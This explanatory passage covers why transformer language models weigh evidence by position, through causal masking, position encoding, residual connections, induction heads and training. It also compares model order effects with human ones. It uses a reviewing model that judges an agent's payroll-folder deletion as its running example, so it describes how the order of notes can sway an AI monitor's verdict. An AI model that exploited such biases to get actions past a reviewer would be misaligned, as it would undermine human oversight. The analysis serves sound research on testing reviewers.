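The positions of the two notes affect a language model's verdict on the payroll folder, even though both are in its context and it doesn't have to remember one while it reads the other. Part of this effect comes from the network's design and is present even before training. The rest comes from what the model learns.

### Attention, causal masking and position encoding

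Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass information between words through an operation called attention. A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen.

In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's current vector. Multiplying token i's query by token j's key gives a score, zᵢⱼ, which is high when the two match. The model converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

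> Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / [exp(zᵢ₁) + exp(zᵢ₂) + … + exp(zᵢᵢ)]

Token i then receives an average of the values, with token j's value weighted by Aᵢⱼ. The sum stops at i because of causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers use causal masking because they train models to predict the next token, which would be trivial if the model had access to that token.

Because of causal masking, the model's computation depends on the order of the notes. If the warning comes first, the model can use it when processing the reassurance, but it processes the warning without access to the reassurance. Swapping the notes reverses this. The verdict is the next token after the file, so the model computes it from the vector at the last position, which must contain any information from the two notes that the verdict depends on.

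The scores so far depend only on what the vectors contain, so a token a thousand places back can score as high as a neighbour. Most models therefore add a position encoding. ALiBi subtracts a penalty of m × (i − j) from each score, where m sets how fast attention falls with distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score also depends on how far apart the tokens are. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under simplifying assumptions, RoPE also makes attention fall with distance, though much more gradually than ALiBi does.

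### Why depth favours early text

Wu and colleagues also show that causal masking increases the influence of early text with every layer. For example, suppose a model with no position encoding reads three tokens, A, B and C, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, A's position still contains only A, B's contains half A and half B, and C's contains one third each of A, B and C.

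In the second layer, C again takes a third from each position, but those positions now contain mixtures:

> Share of A = ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 11/18
>
> Share of B = ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 5/18
>
> Share of C = ⅓ × ⅓ = 2/18

A's share grows because its content reaches C both directly and through B, while C's own content has only the direct route. After a third layer, the shares are 79% for A, 18% for B and 4% for C.

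The result holds even when attention is unequal. The formula for Aᵢⱼ never gives exactly zero, so every token keeps some connection to the first one, and Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers accumulate. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it.

They tested the prediction on small attention networks. Each network was given eight labelled items, then one of them again, and had to output that item's label. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the training data did not favour any position. The trained networks still did better when the matching item came early, and the difference was larger in deeper networks.

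### What favours later text

Position encodings counter the pull towards early tokens by favouring recent ones. Suppose that each step back halves a token's share of attention, so C attends to C, B and A in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. After two layers, C's position contains 32% A, 35% B and 33% C. The strong pull towards A is gone, and B now has the most influence. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' general result for ALiBi that influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers after the first and m is the slope of the distance penalty. A steeper penalty moves the peak towards recent text, and extra layers move it towards early text.

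That can't explain why models often use the middle of a text least ("lost in the middle"). The residual connection is also part of the explanation. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing vector rather than replacing the vector, so some of each token's content stays where it is. If attention is equal but supplies only half of each new vector, C's position after two layers contains 23/72 A, 17/72 B and 32/72 C, so the last token has the most influence and the middle one the least.

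The table compares these cases and adds two deeper networks.

| How information moves | A (first) | B (middle) | C (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, 2 layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention halves with each step back, 2 layers | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Equal attention, half of each vector kept, 2 layers | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Equal attention, half of each vector kept, 10 layers | 90% | 8% | 2% |
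| Equal attention, nine-tenths of each vector kept, 10 layers | 30% | 19% | 50% |

If each layer keeps half of each vector, the last token's influence is preserved for only a few layers. In a deep network, later text keeps its influence only if attention changes each vector slightly at each layer.

Trained models seem to work this way. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated attention's contribution in each layer of ten models with 28 to 80 layers, and used the estimates to predict how much each input position would influence the next token. They then measured that influence directly by calculating how much a small change at each position would alter the model's prediction. To match the measurements, the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length. The figure was 60% when they assumed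 that attention supplied half of every vector, and 62% when they assumed no residual connections. In many of the measured profiles, influence was highest at the beginning and end of the text.

For the ALiBi models, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalty and the estimated contributions, not the content of the texts. This is strong evidence that the design produces much of the pattern. The evidence from the RoPE models is weaker because the predictions also used the models' own attention, averaged over many texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues also increased or decreased attention's contribution in six models, and the influence of early and late text changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

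Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U-shaped influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Removing RoPE hardly changed the shape. The U-shape remained in a trained version of the network, with added spikes. When the input consisted of excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the boundaries between excerpts. The file a reviewing model reads is usually a collection of separate documents too, so moving a note could change its influence by changing both its distance from the end and which boundaries it is near.

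Chowdhury concludes that residual connections, rather than position encodings, cause the advantage of recent text. The experiment supports this for untrained networks. With random weights, queries and keys have no relationship for RoPE to alter, so RoPE could not have had an effect in these networks, even if it has one after training. In Wu and colleagues' trained networks, both RoPE and a distance penalty moved the preference towards later items.

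Older evidence also links position encoding to recency in a trained model's choices. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested an early Llama model and GPT-J on classification tasks with labeled examples in the prompt. Both models' accuracy depended on the order of the examples. When the researchers reduced the position term in the attention operations that handle these examples, accuracy varied less on all five datasets, on average by about a quarter for Llama and an eighth for GPT-J. Most of the sensitivity remained, possibly because the change did not alter the earlier layers.

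### Recency from layer to layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found more primacy in a model's earlier layers than in its later ones, although the reverse might seem likely if each layer adds to the influence of early text. They gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B passages of ten words. For each layer, they calculated how much the vector at each position contributed to the prediction of the next word. The passages were overlapping sections of longer texts, arranged so that every word appeared once in each of the ten positions. Differences between positions therefore could not come from the words themselves.

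If importance were spread evenly, the last two words would have 20% of it. They had about 30% to 40% in early layers, and their share rose steadily until the final layer, where almost all the importance was at the last position. The first two words' share peaked in early layers, above 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and then fell. Scrambling the words of a text hardly changed these profiles (correlations above 0.99), so they don't depend on grammar or meaning. In 50-word passages, the middle words also became noticeably less important.

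These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues', because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues track information from the original tokens, while Rahimi and colleagues measure the vectors at each position, which in later layers include information from earlier words. In the three-token example, all the information for the next prediction is at C's position after two layers, but 61% of it came from A. The rise must also end near 100% in any transformer, since the model computes the next word from the vector at the last position. The layer-by-layer measurements therefore show when a model gathers information at the end of the text, but not how much the latest words influence the prediction overall.

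The effect of position also depended on the type of word. Words such as "the" and "of" had relatively more importance when they came late, while nouns, verbs and other content words had relatively more when they came early. In a warning such as "the payroll program opened a file", the content words contain most of what matters for the verdict, so an average over all words may overstate the recency effect for evidence.

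Some newer designs alternate layers that can use the whole text with layers limited to a short window. In models of this type, *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) also found a recency bias that grew smoothly with depth. The pattern was very similar at 120 million and 350 million parameters, though both sizes are tiny by current standards.

### Heads that copy from earlier text

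Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and some heads have recognisable functions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If "Alvarez" followed "Officer" once, the head makes "Alvarez" more likely the next time "Officer" appears.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested which earlier occurrence of a token a model copies from when there are several. Each prompt repeated one token many times, followed each time by different random tokens, and ended with the repeated token. The model could continue with whatever had followed any of the earlier occurrences. Averaging over 5,000 random prompts removed the effect of particular words, leaving only the effect of position.

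All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences, but they differed in which occurrences they favoured. Mistral 7B favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones. Gemma 2 9B favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and moved towards the end when there were more. Falcon-Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention heads, so a preference for certain positions doesn't require attention.

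The researchers then disabled between 1 and 100 of the strongest induction heads in four transformers and, separately, the same number of random heads. Disabling induction heads reduced copying more in 13 of 16 comparisons. The median difference in probability was only about 0.0035 percentage points, but the probabilities themselves were small because each prompt contained many possible continuations.

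In a harder test, the prompt contained five short sequences that shared a middle token but had different endings, separated by 200 random tokens. The models then saw a cue from one sequence and had to supply its ending. Retrieval was weakest for sequences in the middle of the prompt. Without their induction heads, the models often spread their probability over the endings of several sequences.

Induction heads clearly help models recall which item followed another. The experiments don't show that these heads cause primacy or recency, because disabling them weakened recall in general. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that heavy attention to the start of a text might influence which earlier occurrence of a token an induction head finds. They did not test this, but it would explain how models with similar induction heads can have different patterns of primacy and recency.

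A reviewing model could confuse two log entries in the same way. If several deletion requests share a phrase such as "backup confirmed", the model may attach the outcome of one request to another. A tester should therefore include files with several similar requests as well as files with only one request.

### What the training task rewards

Models trained to recall different parts of a list develop different position effects. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task, borrowed from memory research, was to repeat the whole list in any order. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

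Models trained to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly but tended to start at the beginning. Those trained to recall the last few words were best at the latest ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the middle of the list worst, while Llama still recalled nearly everything but started from either end. The same pattern appeared in a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the models saw part of a sequence and filled in what came next. Llama's accuracy again fell much less in the middle than GPT-2's.

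The training task nearly guarantees the recency result, since a model that only ever has to repeat the last seven words does not need the earlier ones. The result matters because ordinary text may reward recency too. If the next word usually depends more on the last sentence than on the first page, a model trained on such text should favour what is recent. The experiment shows that training that rewards recency is enough to produce it, but not how much of the recency in commercial models comes from such training.

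Primacy is more surprising because the whole-list task rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing in one direction. They gave the task to a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, and to T5, a transformer whose reading stage lets each word draw on the words before and after it. The recurrent network favoured the beginning of the list, while T5 recalled all positions about equally and was equally likely to start its recall at any of them. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so training the same network with and without the mask that hides later words would be a cleaner test.

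In transformers, primacy also depends on attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, recall of the whole list became worse, most of all for the first word. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer recalled the two ends better than the middle, but recall of the last few words hardly changed. Primacy and recency therefore seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms, so a change that removes one may leave the other.

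Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of training depends on the network's design. They trained small networks on data in which the answer was always at the beginning or the end. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst when the answer was in the middle. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

When the training data had no position bias, these networks were not least accurate for information in the middle. This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shape before training, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues measured how often the answer was right. Chowdhury measured how much each position influences the output, because an untrained network can't answer questions. Training can teach a network to use a position accurately even if the design gives that position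 less influence at the start. The design probably sets a tendency that training data can strengthen or weaken.

### What instruction tuning changes

Most of these findings about influence and recall come from models trained to predict text or complete a simple task. A model that reviews an agent's actions has also been through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

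Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. They finetuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, running each combination with three random seeds. If tuning data were the main source of bias, models tuned on the same data should have had similar biases.

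Models resembled each other more when they shared the same original training than when they shared tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly groups separate, grouping by original model scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Llama 2 and Mistral models tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is a weak separation, so models with the same origin still differed a great deal.

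Some of the paper's figures complicate its title's suggestion that the biases exist before tuning. One test used valid arguments to measure belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03. After tuning on their usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 +0.50. Most versions kept these directions when the researchers swapped the tuning data. Tuning therefore brought out a bias that was barely visible before, while the original training determined its direction. This fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 preferred inaction only after chatbot tuning.

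Later training stages can matter too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared successive versions of open models on questions they answered correctly without help, and measured how far a cue in the prompt moved their answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues. In a model with 70 billion parameters, that stage changed only 1.8% of the stored parameters, and by very small amounts. Confidence on questions without a cue did not change reliably, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the difference. A recorded decision in a reviewer's file resembles such a cue, so a company should repeat its tests even after an update that seems minor.

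*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models process repeated information differently from their untuned versions. An agent's log often contains the same message many times, so results from untuned models may be a poor guide to how a tuned model would review it.

None of these comparisons varied the order of evidence, so they don't show whether instruction tuning increases or reduces recency effects in verdicts. To find out, researchers could give a model the same opposing notes in both orders, before and after each stage of tuning, and compare the probability of "approve". Companies rarely release the untuned versions of their best models, but several open models are available in versions from every stage.

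### How the pattern shifts as the context fills

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested whether position effects depend on how much of the window is in use. They placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and increased the total length from 6% of the window to 100%. The six open models they tested had windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian, and others asked for a conclusion drawn from two or more facts.

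When the text filled less than about half of the context window, accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle. With longer texts, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or lower, but stayed about the same for passages at the end. When the text filled the whole window, Llama 3 70B did best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the beginning. The researchers suggest that the models saw mostly short texts in training and had less practice using the beginning of very long ones.

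How much of the context window a text fills may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models lose information in the middle. Studies that used short texts tended to find this loss, while at least one that used about 100,000 tokens did not. If the fraction filled is what matters, the same file could produce different effects in two models with different window sizes.

A file with two short notes about the payroll folder would take up far less than 6% of most windows, so these changes wouldn't affect it. An agent's entire log could come much closer to filling the reviewer's window. If the log begins with the company's safety policy, and the model behaves like those in the experiment, the policy would be in the weakest position as the log grew. The company could test this by asking the same question about the policy after a short log and after one that nearly fills the window.

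Veseli and colleagues also argue that position affects reasoning mostly by affecting whether a model can find the facts it needs. They paired each reasoning question with a question about one of those facts. Qwen2.5 32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the paired factual question right, but 38% when it got that question wrong. The gap for the other models was 24 to 39 points. When a model had found the fact, position had much less effect on its reasoning.

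Part of this link may come from a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no". The two questions in a pair had the same correct answer, so a model that favoured "yes" would tend to get both right or both wrong, even if finding the fact had no effect on its reasoning. After an error on the factual question, four of the six models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the other question, which this tendency could cause. Testing pairs with opposite correct answers would show how much of the link comes from it.

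### From influence and recall to a verdict

A model can find both notes about the folder and still give one of them too much weight. In the criminal cases that Bessis and colleagues used, each side's evidence was a short passage. GPT-4o's ratings of guilt changed with the order of the evidence, and a failure to find a passage seems unlikely to explain why. Better recall from the middle of long texts might not change that effect.

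The measures of influence also show only how much the output would change if the text at one position changed slightly, not the direction of the change. A reassurance with a lot of influence could make the model more willing to approve the deletion, or could make the earlier warning seem more serious by contrast. Averages over ordinary web text don't distinguish these cases. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and task performance to future work, even for simple retrieval.

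Igoe and colleagues' biology experiment also provides direct evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine how a model weighs evidence. Ibis0 had the same architecture as Qwen3, but after extra training it favoured early evidence much less when it answered directly. If the mask and the residual connections alone explained the bias, both models would have the same bias.

The surrounding text can change the size of a single model's position bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured position bias in Gemma 4 under ten conditions that differed in features such as the header and the number of cues. The model favoured earlier material in all ten, but the bias was about five times as large in one condition as in another. A company therefore can't apply a single figure for a model's position bias to every prompt.

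A direct test would be to apply Herasimchyk and colleagues' intervention to a model weighing a warning against a reassurance. Reducing attention's contribution in each layer should give later text more influence. If the verdict then moved towards whichever note came last, in both orders and by an amount matching the change in influence, the architecture would explain at least part of the recency effect. If the influence changed but the verdict did not, the cause would have to be how the model had learned to use the evidence.

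## Whether the causes are the same as in people

People and GPT-4o both rated defendants as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, even though people have no causal mask or residual connections. If the two recency effects have the same cause, a company can use decades of research on jurors and doctors to decide how its reviewing model should read evidence.

An order effect that runs in the same direction in a model and in people is weak evidence of a shared cause. The effect can only favour earlier or later evidence, so a model with unrelated causes would still match people about half the time. Even if a shared cause guaranteed a match, seeing one would only raise even odds of a shared cause to two to one. More detailed matches are stronger evidence, such as a delay or distraction changing the order effect in the same way in both.

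Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation. Models may copy biases from the human text they learn from. People and models may develop similar biases because both have to process information in sequence. Or the resemblance may be superficial and the causes unrelated. More than one explanation could be right, because loss aversion and recency may have different origins.

### Copying from human text

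Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether reading about a bias makes a model more biased. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B the abstract of a paper on loss aversion, then asked them to accept or reject coin tosses that could win $6 or lose various amounts. They estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains, where 1 means equally and 2 means twice as heavily. GPT-4o scored 1.79 after an abstract that reported 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's scores differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

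The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that took this literally would make the same choices as the people in the research, so the result may show that the models were following the instruction more than copying people. Another experiment apparently had no such instruction. It described invented participants who either avoided or sought risky coin tosses, and the models' choices again moved towards the participants'. The effect was almost the same whether the prompt mentioned 43 participants or 10,583.

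These experiments show that models copy behaviour described in text they have just been given, but not that their usual biases come from training text. Itzhak and colleagues provide more relevant evidence that biases follow a model's original training, but it doesn't identify human text as the source. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. Llama 2 and Mistral have more similar designs and showed the same pattern, but their training could differ in how texts were selected and filtered as well as in the human judgments those texts contain.

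Copying human writing is a more natural explanation for loss aversion than for order effects. People often write about how much they hate losing money, but a written verdict rarely records the order in which its author learned the facts. A model could still learn about order effects from psychology papers that describe them.

### When the model knows the experiment

Models learn to predict text, including descriptions of famous psychology experiments and their results. When a prompt resembles one of these experiments, the most predictable continuation may be the answer that people gave. A model can therefore reproduce a bias without having whatever causes it in people, much as a psychology student who knows the results could fill in a questionnaire the way a typical participant would.

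Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook task or an invented equivalent. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people say which line matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

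| Effect | Textbook task, unnamed | Invented task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: answers that follow the group | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% | about 37% |
| Framing: extra choices of the sure option under gain wording | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring: 0 is no effect, 1 repeats the anchor | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
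| Sunk cost: extra decisions to continue after past spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 points |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When the model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then switched to the group's answer. A tester who used only prompts that named the experiment would have concluded that the model gives in easily to social pressure.

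Naming the experiment may instruct the model rather than remind it, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment hints that it should conform. Bose suggests giving the wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but hasn't run that test. The name isn't always enough, since two Llama models that were given it almost never conformed unless the prompt also described them as valuing group harmony. The framing result from prompts that didn't name the experiment is also limited, because the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, which left little room for an effect to show.

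Naming the experiment barely changed anchoring. The anchor did not affect the model's answer when the model could already give the quantity without it. When the quantity was invented, the model repeated the anchor, which may have been a reasonable guess because no other number was available. An anchor influences people, however, even when they have some knowledge of the answer.

Bose tested every effect except conformity on this one model, and none of the experiments varied the order of evidence. The results are still a reason for a company to test its reviewer on invented cases and to leave the name of the bias out of the prompt.

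### Stronger illusions than people's

In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) compared 14 models with 60 people on five illusions about time. Each question described two events of equal length and asked which felt longer, either to the character or to the reader. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing household tasks or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. When asked which felt longer to the character in pairs like this, people chose the empty period 70% of the time and models chose it 84% of the time.

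People showed the predicted illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and perspective. The models also tended toward the predicted answer in all seven, and overall they chose it 17 percentage points more often than people did.

A model has never lived through a boring evening, so its answer can't come from a distorted sense of time like the one in laboratory studies. The human participants weren't living through these events either, so they may have been reporting their beliefs about boring evenings, which a model could also learn from text.

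Copying can also explain why the models' effects were stronger than people's. If 70% of people would choose the empty evening, a model that always gives the majority answer will choose it every time. Careless human answers could explain some of the gap, because people had instructions to answer within about 15 seconds. Random guesses pull the average towards 50%, but about two in five human answers would have to be guesses to bring 84% down to 70%.

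To test whether the models were reacting to telltale words, the researchers also had another model remove words that named or evaluated the difference between the stories, such as "unfamiliar", while keeping the events. Three of the five illusions hardly changed. The tendency to judge unfamiliar tasks as longer weakened but stayed well above chance. The preference for the empty period fell towards chance when the question was about the character, but when it was about the reader, the models leaned further towards the busy period, as the psychological literature predicts. Most of the effects therefore don't depend on these words alone, though a model could still recognise the situation from the events.

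Qwen3 32B cited psychological research or a named theory in 38.6% of its written reasoning without being asked for a psychological explanation. It chose the predicted answer 80.7% of the time when it cited them and 81.7% when it didn't. Mentioning the research evidently made no difference, but research that the model was trained on and did not mention could still have influenced its answers.

### A shared problem of reading in sequence

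Salvatore and colleagues trained models only on artificial lists, and the models still developed primacy and recency effects. This is the best evidence against copying as a complete explanation.

The researchers connect this result to rational analysis, a theory that human memory is adapted to the demands of the environment. Recent information is more likely to matter again, and people forget at a rate similar to that at which topics stop recurring in news articles and emails. When people have to recall a whole list, starting from the beginning can be the best strategy. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly connects predicting which memory a person will need with predicting the next word of a text.

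This is a good account of recall, but not of how a reviewer weighs what it recalls. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues more broadly that causal masking makes primacy, anchoring and order effects unavoidable in language models, and that limits on human working memory pose a comparable problem. It doesn't claim that the mechanisms are the same.

Their argument starts with a measure of early advantage called positional privilege. For position j in a text of n tokens, it adds up the attention that j receives from itself and every later position:

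> Φ(j) = sum over all layers of (Aⱼⱼ + Aⱼ₊₁,ⱼ + … + Aₙⱼ)

With three tokens, one layer and equal attention, A scores 1 + ½ + ⅓ = 1.83, B scores ½ + ⅓ = 0.83 and C scores ⅓ = 0.33. A's score is 5.5 times C's, but the model computes its verdict from the last position, which in this layer draws equally on all three tokens. The score adds up the attention a token receives from every position, so it doesn't measure the token's influence on the verdict. It also leaves out the residual connection.

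An earlier position scores higher than a later one when attention is equal, but the paper's first result wrongly extends this to all cases. In the sequence A, B, C, if B and C both attend almost entirely to B, then B scores about 2 and A about 1. The proof omits a term for the difference in how much attention later tokens give to the two positions.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem proves only that reversing the order of some input changes the probability of some output, although it is presented as proof that primacy bias is unavoidable. The proof assumes that the model's output depends on position, which is nearly the same as what it proves. The paper's definition of primacy also ignores the direction of the change. A reviewer that blocks a deletion with 60% probability when a warning comes last and 40% when it comes first would meet the definition, even though this is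 a recency effect.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model will favour the first note, or that the effect will be large enough to change a verdict. An attention advantage for earlier text also can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to the later evidence in the criminal cases.

According to the second theorem, a model's estimate must contain some information about an earlier anchor. Attention passes information about the anchor forward, but later steps could cancel it before the model answers. An estimate that moved away from the anchor would also contain information about it, even though moving away is the opposite of anchoring.

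The paper's illustration of this theorem gives an impossible number, putting the information at 3.2 nats or more for a typical model. If a prompt contains one of two equally likely anchors, as in a test with one high and one low value, an answer can contain at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats about which one it was.

The third theorem concerns removing order effects by averaging over every possible order, which takes n! runs for n items. Ten items need more than 3.6 million runs, but the pair of notes about the folder needs only two. The theorem doesn't rule out other methods that take less computation.

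### The tests on models and people

Wu, Guo and Yiu tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, all now out of date, with an irrelevant anchor in one of eight sentences. An exponential decline in anchoring with position explained 89% of the variation, compared with 81% for the next-best curve. This supports the claim that earlier anchors had more influence on these models. It supports the theory less strongly, because equal attention would produce a different curve. To get the exponential curve, the theory also assumes that attention fades with distance, which on its own would give later text more influence.

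They then used the curve to predict the size of the effect in people. With the fitted rate of 0.0127 and a working-memory capacity of four items, the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.0127 × 4), or about 0.05. To reach the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, they had to multiply this by a constant of roughly 7 to 11, which they set from earlier research on human anchoring, so most of the predicted size came from human data rather than from the models.

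In the first human experiment, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, seeing the anchor either before or after the background information. Early anchors had more influence. On an index where lower values mean stronger anchoring, the average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which is inside the predicted range, but its own averages and spreads give about 0.79 and its test statistic gives about 0.76, both well above the range.

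In the second experiment, 175 people remembered either two or six digits while they made their estimates. Remembering six digits increased the advantage of early anchors (p = 0.003 for the interaction). The position effect was also larger in people with less working memory: 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest third, 0.42 in the middle third and 0.24 in the highest.

The evidence on individual differences is weaker than it looks. Each person saw anchors in only one position, so the position effect couldn't be measured for individuals, and it's unclear how the researchers calculated the reported correlation of −0.38 between working memory and that effect. Each third contained about 58 people, or roughly 29 per position if they were evenly split. A standard 95% interval would then extend about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, more than twice as wide as the paper's, and the difference between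 the highest and lowest thirds could be due to chance.

The digit task is still useful evidence that limited memory contributes to an early advantage in people. It can't show that models share this cause, because the researchers gave no model a comparable task. Early anchors might also have changed how people interpreted the background information, which would not require limited memory.

A result from state-space models, a different kind of network, partly supports the shared-problem account. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reported that one such model, Falcon-Mamba, recalled items at the beginning and end of a sequence better than those in the middle. Wu, Guo and Yiu later described position effects in state-space models as untested. The Falcon-Mamba result suggests that processing text in sequence may be enough to produce position effects. Positional privilege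 can't explain them in this model, because it is a sum of attention and Falcon-Mamba has no attention.

### The case for a superficial resemblance

The argument that the causes are unrelated rests mainly on differences between the biases of models and those of people. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviewed studies of models up to GPT-4 and listed at least 13 human-like biases and habits of judgment, but also seven human tendencies that the models lacked. Listing only the similarities would have made the models seem much more like people.

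Even similar curves can hide important differences. *The Interference Gap* (2026) compares human recall with two systems that search stored information, DPR and HippoRAG.

| | Item 1 | Item 10 | Item 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.3% | 52.1% | 84.7% |
| DPR | 89.2% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| HippoRAG | 86.4% | 68.9% | 78.1% |

People and both systems did worst on the middle item, but people did best at the end and the systems did best at the beginning. HippoRAG almost matched people on a separate measure of how much related facts interfere with one another, so a close match on one measure is weak evidence of a match on another. These systems retrieve information rather than write text, but the same caution applies to language models.

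Wording is another source of mismatches. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers to moral scenarios did not consistently stay close to people's when the scenarios were reworded. If a model matched people because it judged as they do, it should still match them after changes that barely affect their answers.

Mismatches between a bias in people and in language models rule out identical causes, but the causes could partly overlap. People and models could both have trouble combining evidence in sequence and still differ in the size or direction of the bias, because one forgets and the other doesn't. However, this explanation can excuse any mismatch unless its supporters specify in advance which details should match.

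### Observations that could separate the causes

| Observation | What it could reveal | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the question | A shared cause should make an early question affect people and models alike | Opposite effects in Cekinmez and colleagues' comparison, but more recency in both in the criminal cases |
| Memory load | Limited working memory predicts a stronger bias when people must remember something else | A larger advantage for early anchors in people, with no matching test in models |
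| Delay | Human memories fade with time, but text in a model's context does not | Bessis and colleagues proposed filler text before the question but did not test it |
| Reversed biases | Simple copying predicts the human direction | Framing reversed in Kraishan's scenarios but not in Zhang and colleagues' |
| Internal interventions | Changing a model's internal activity can show what produces its bias | Pathways for anchoring and partial control of several biases, with no equivalent experiment in people |

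A fair memory test for models is hard to design, because asking a model to remember six digits doesn't push other text out of its context. Filling the context window may be the nearest equivalent. In Veseli and colleagues' experiments, filling it weakened models' use of information at the beginning, whereas remembering more digits strengthened the advantage of early information in people. But the models had to find facts and the people had to resist an anchor, so the tasks were too different to settle whether the causes are the same.

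The effect of a delay would be easier to test. Researchers could give people and models the two notes about the folder, then an unrelated passage, then the question. If people favor the later note because it is fresher in their memory, that preference should fade during the passage. In a model, the passage would only move the notes further from the question, and varying its length would show whether that distance matters.

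Internal interventions have made the most progress with anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how an anchor changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers, but explicitly drew no conclusion about human mechanisms. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the effect. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice estimation questions, each preceded by an irrelevant number in a sentence about a slot machine. They then ran the same questions without the number, but replaced the model's internal activity with activity from the anchored version everywhere except along selected pathways. If the model still favoured the correct answer as strongly as it had without the replacement, those pathways accounted for the anchor's effect.

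High and low anchors worked through nearly the same layers within each model. These were mostly middle and later layers in Qwen and mostly earlier ones in Llama. Instruction tuning changed which pathways mattered most, but the layers involved stayed much the same. Two models can therefore produce the same bias in different layers, though they might still be performing the same operation.

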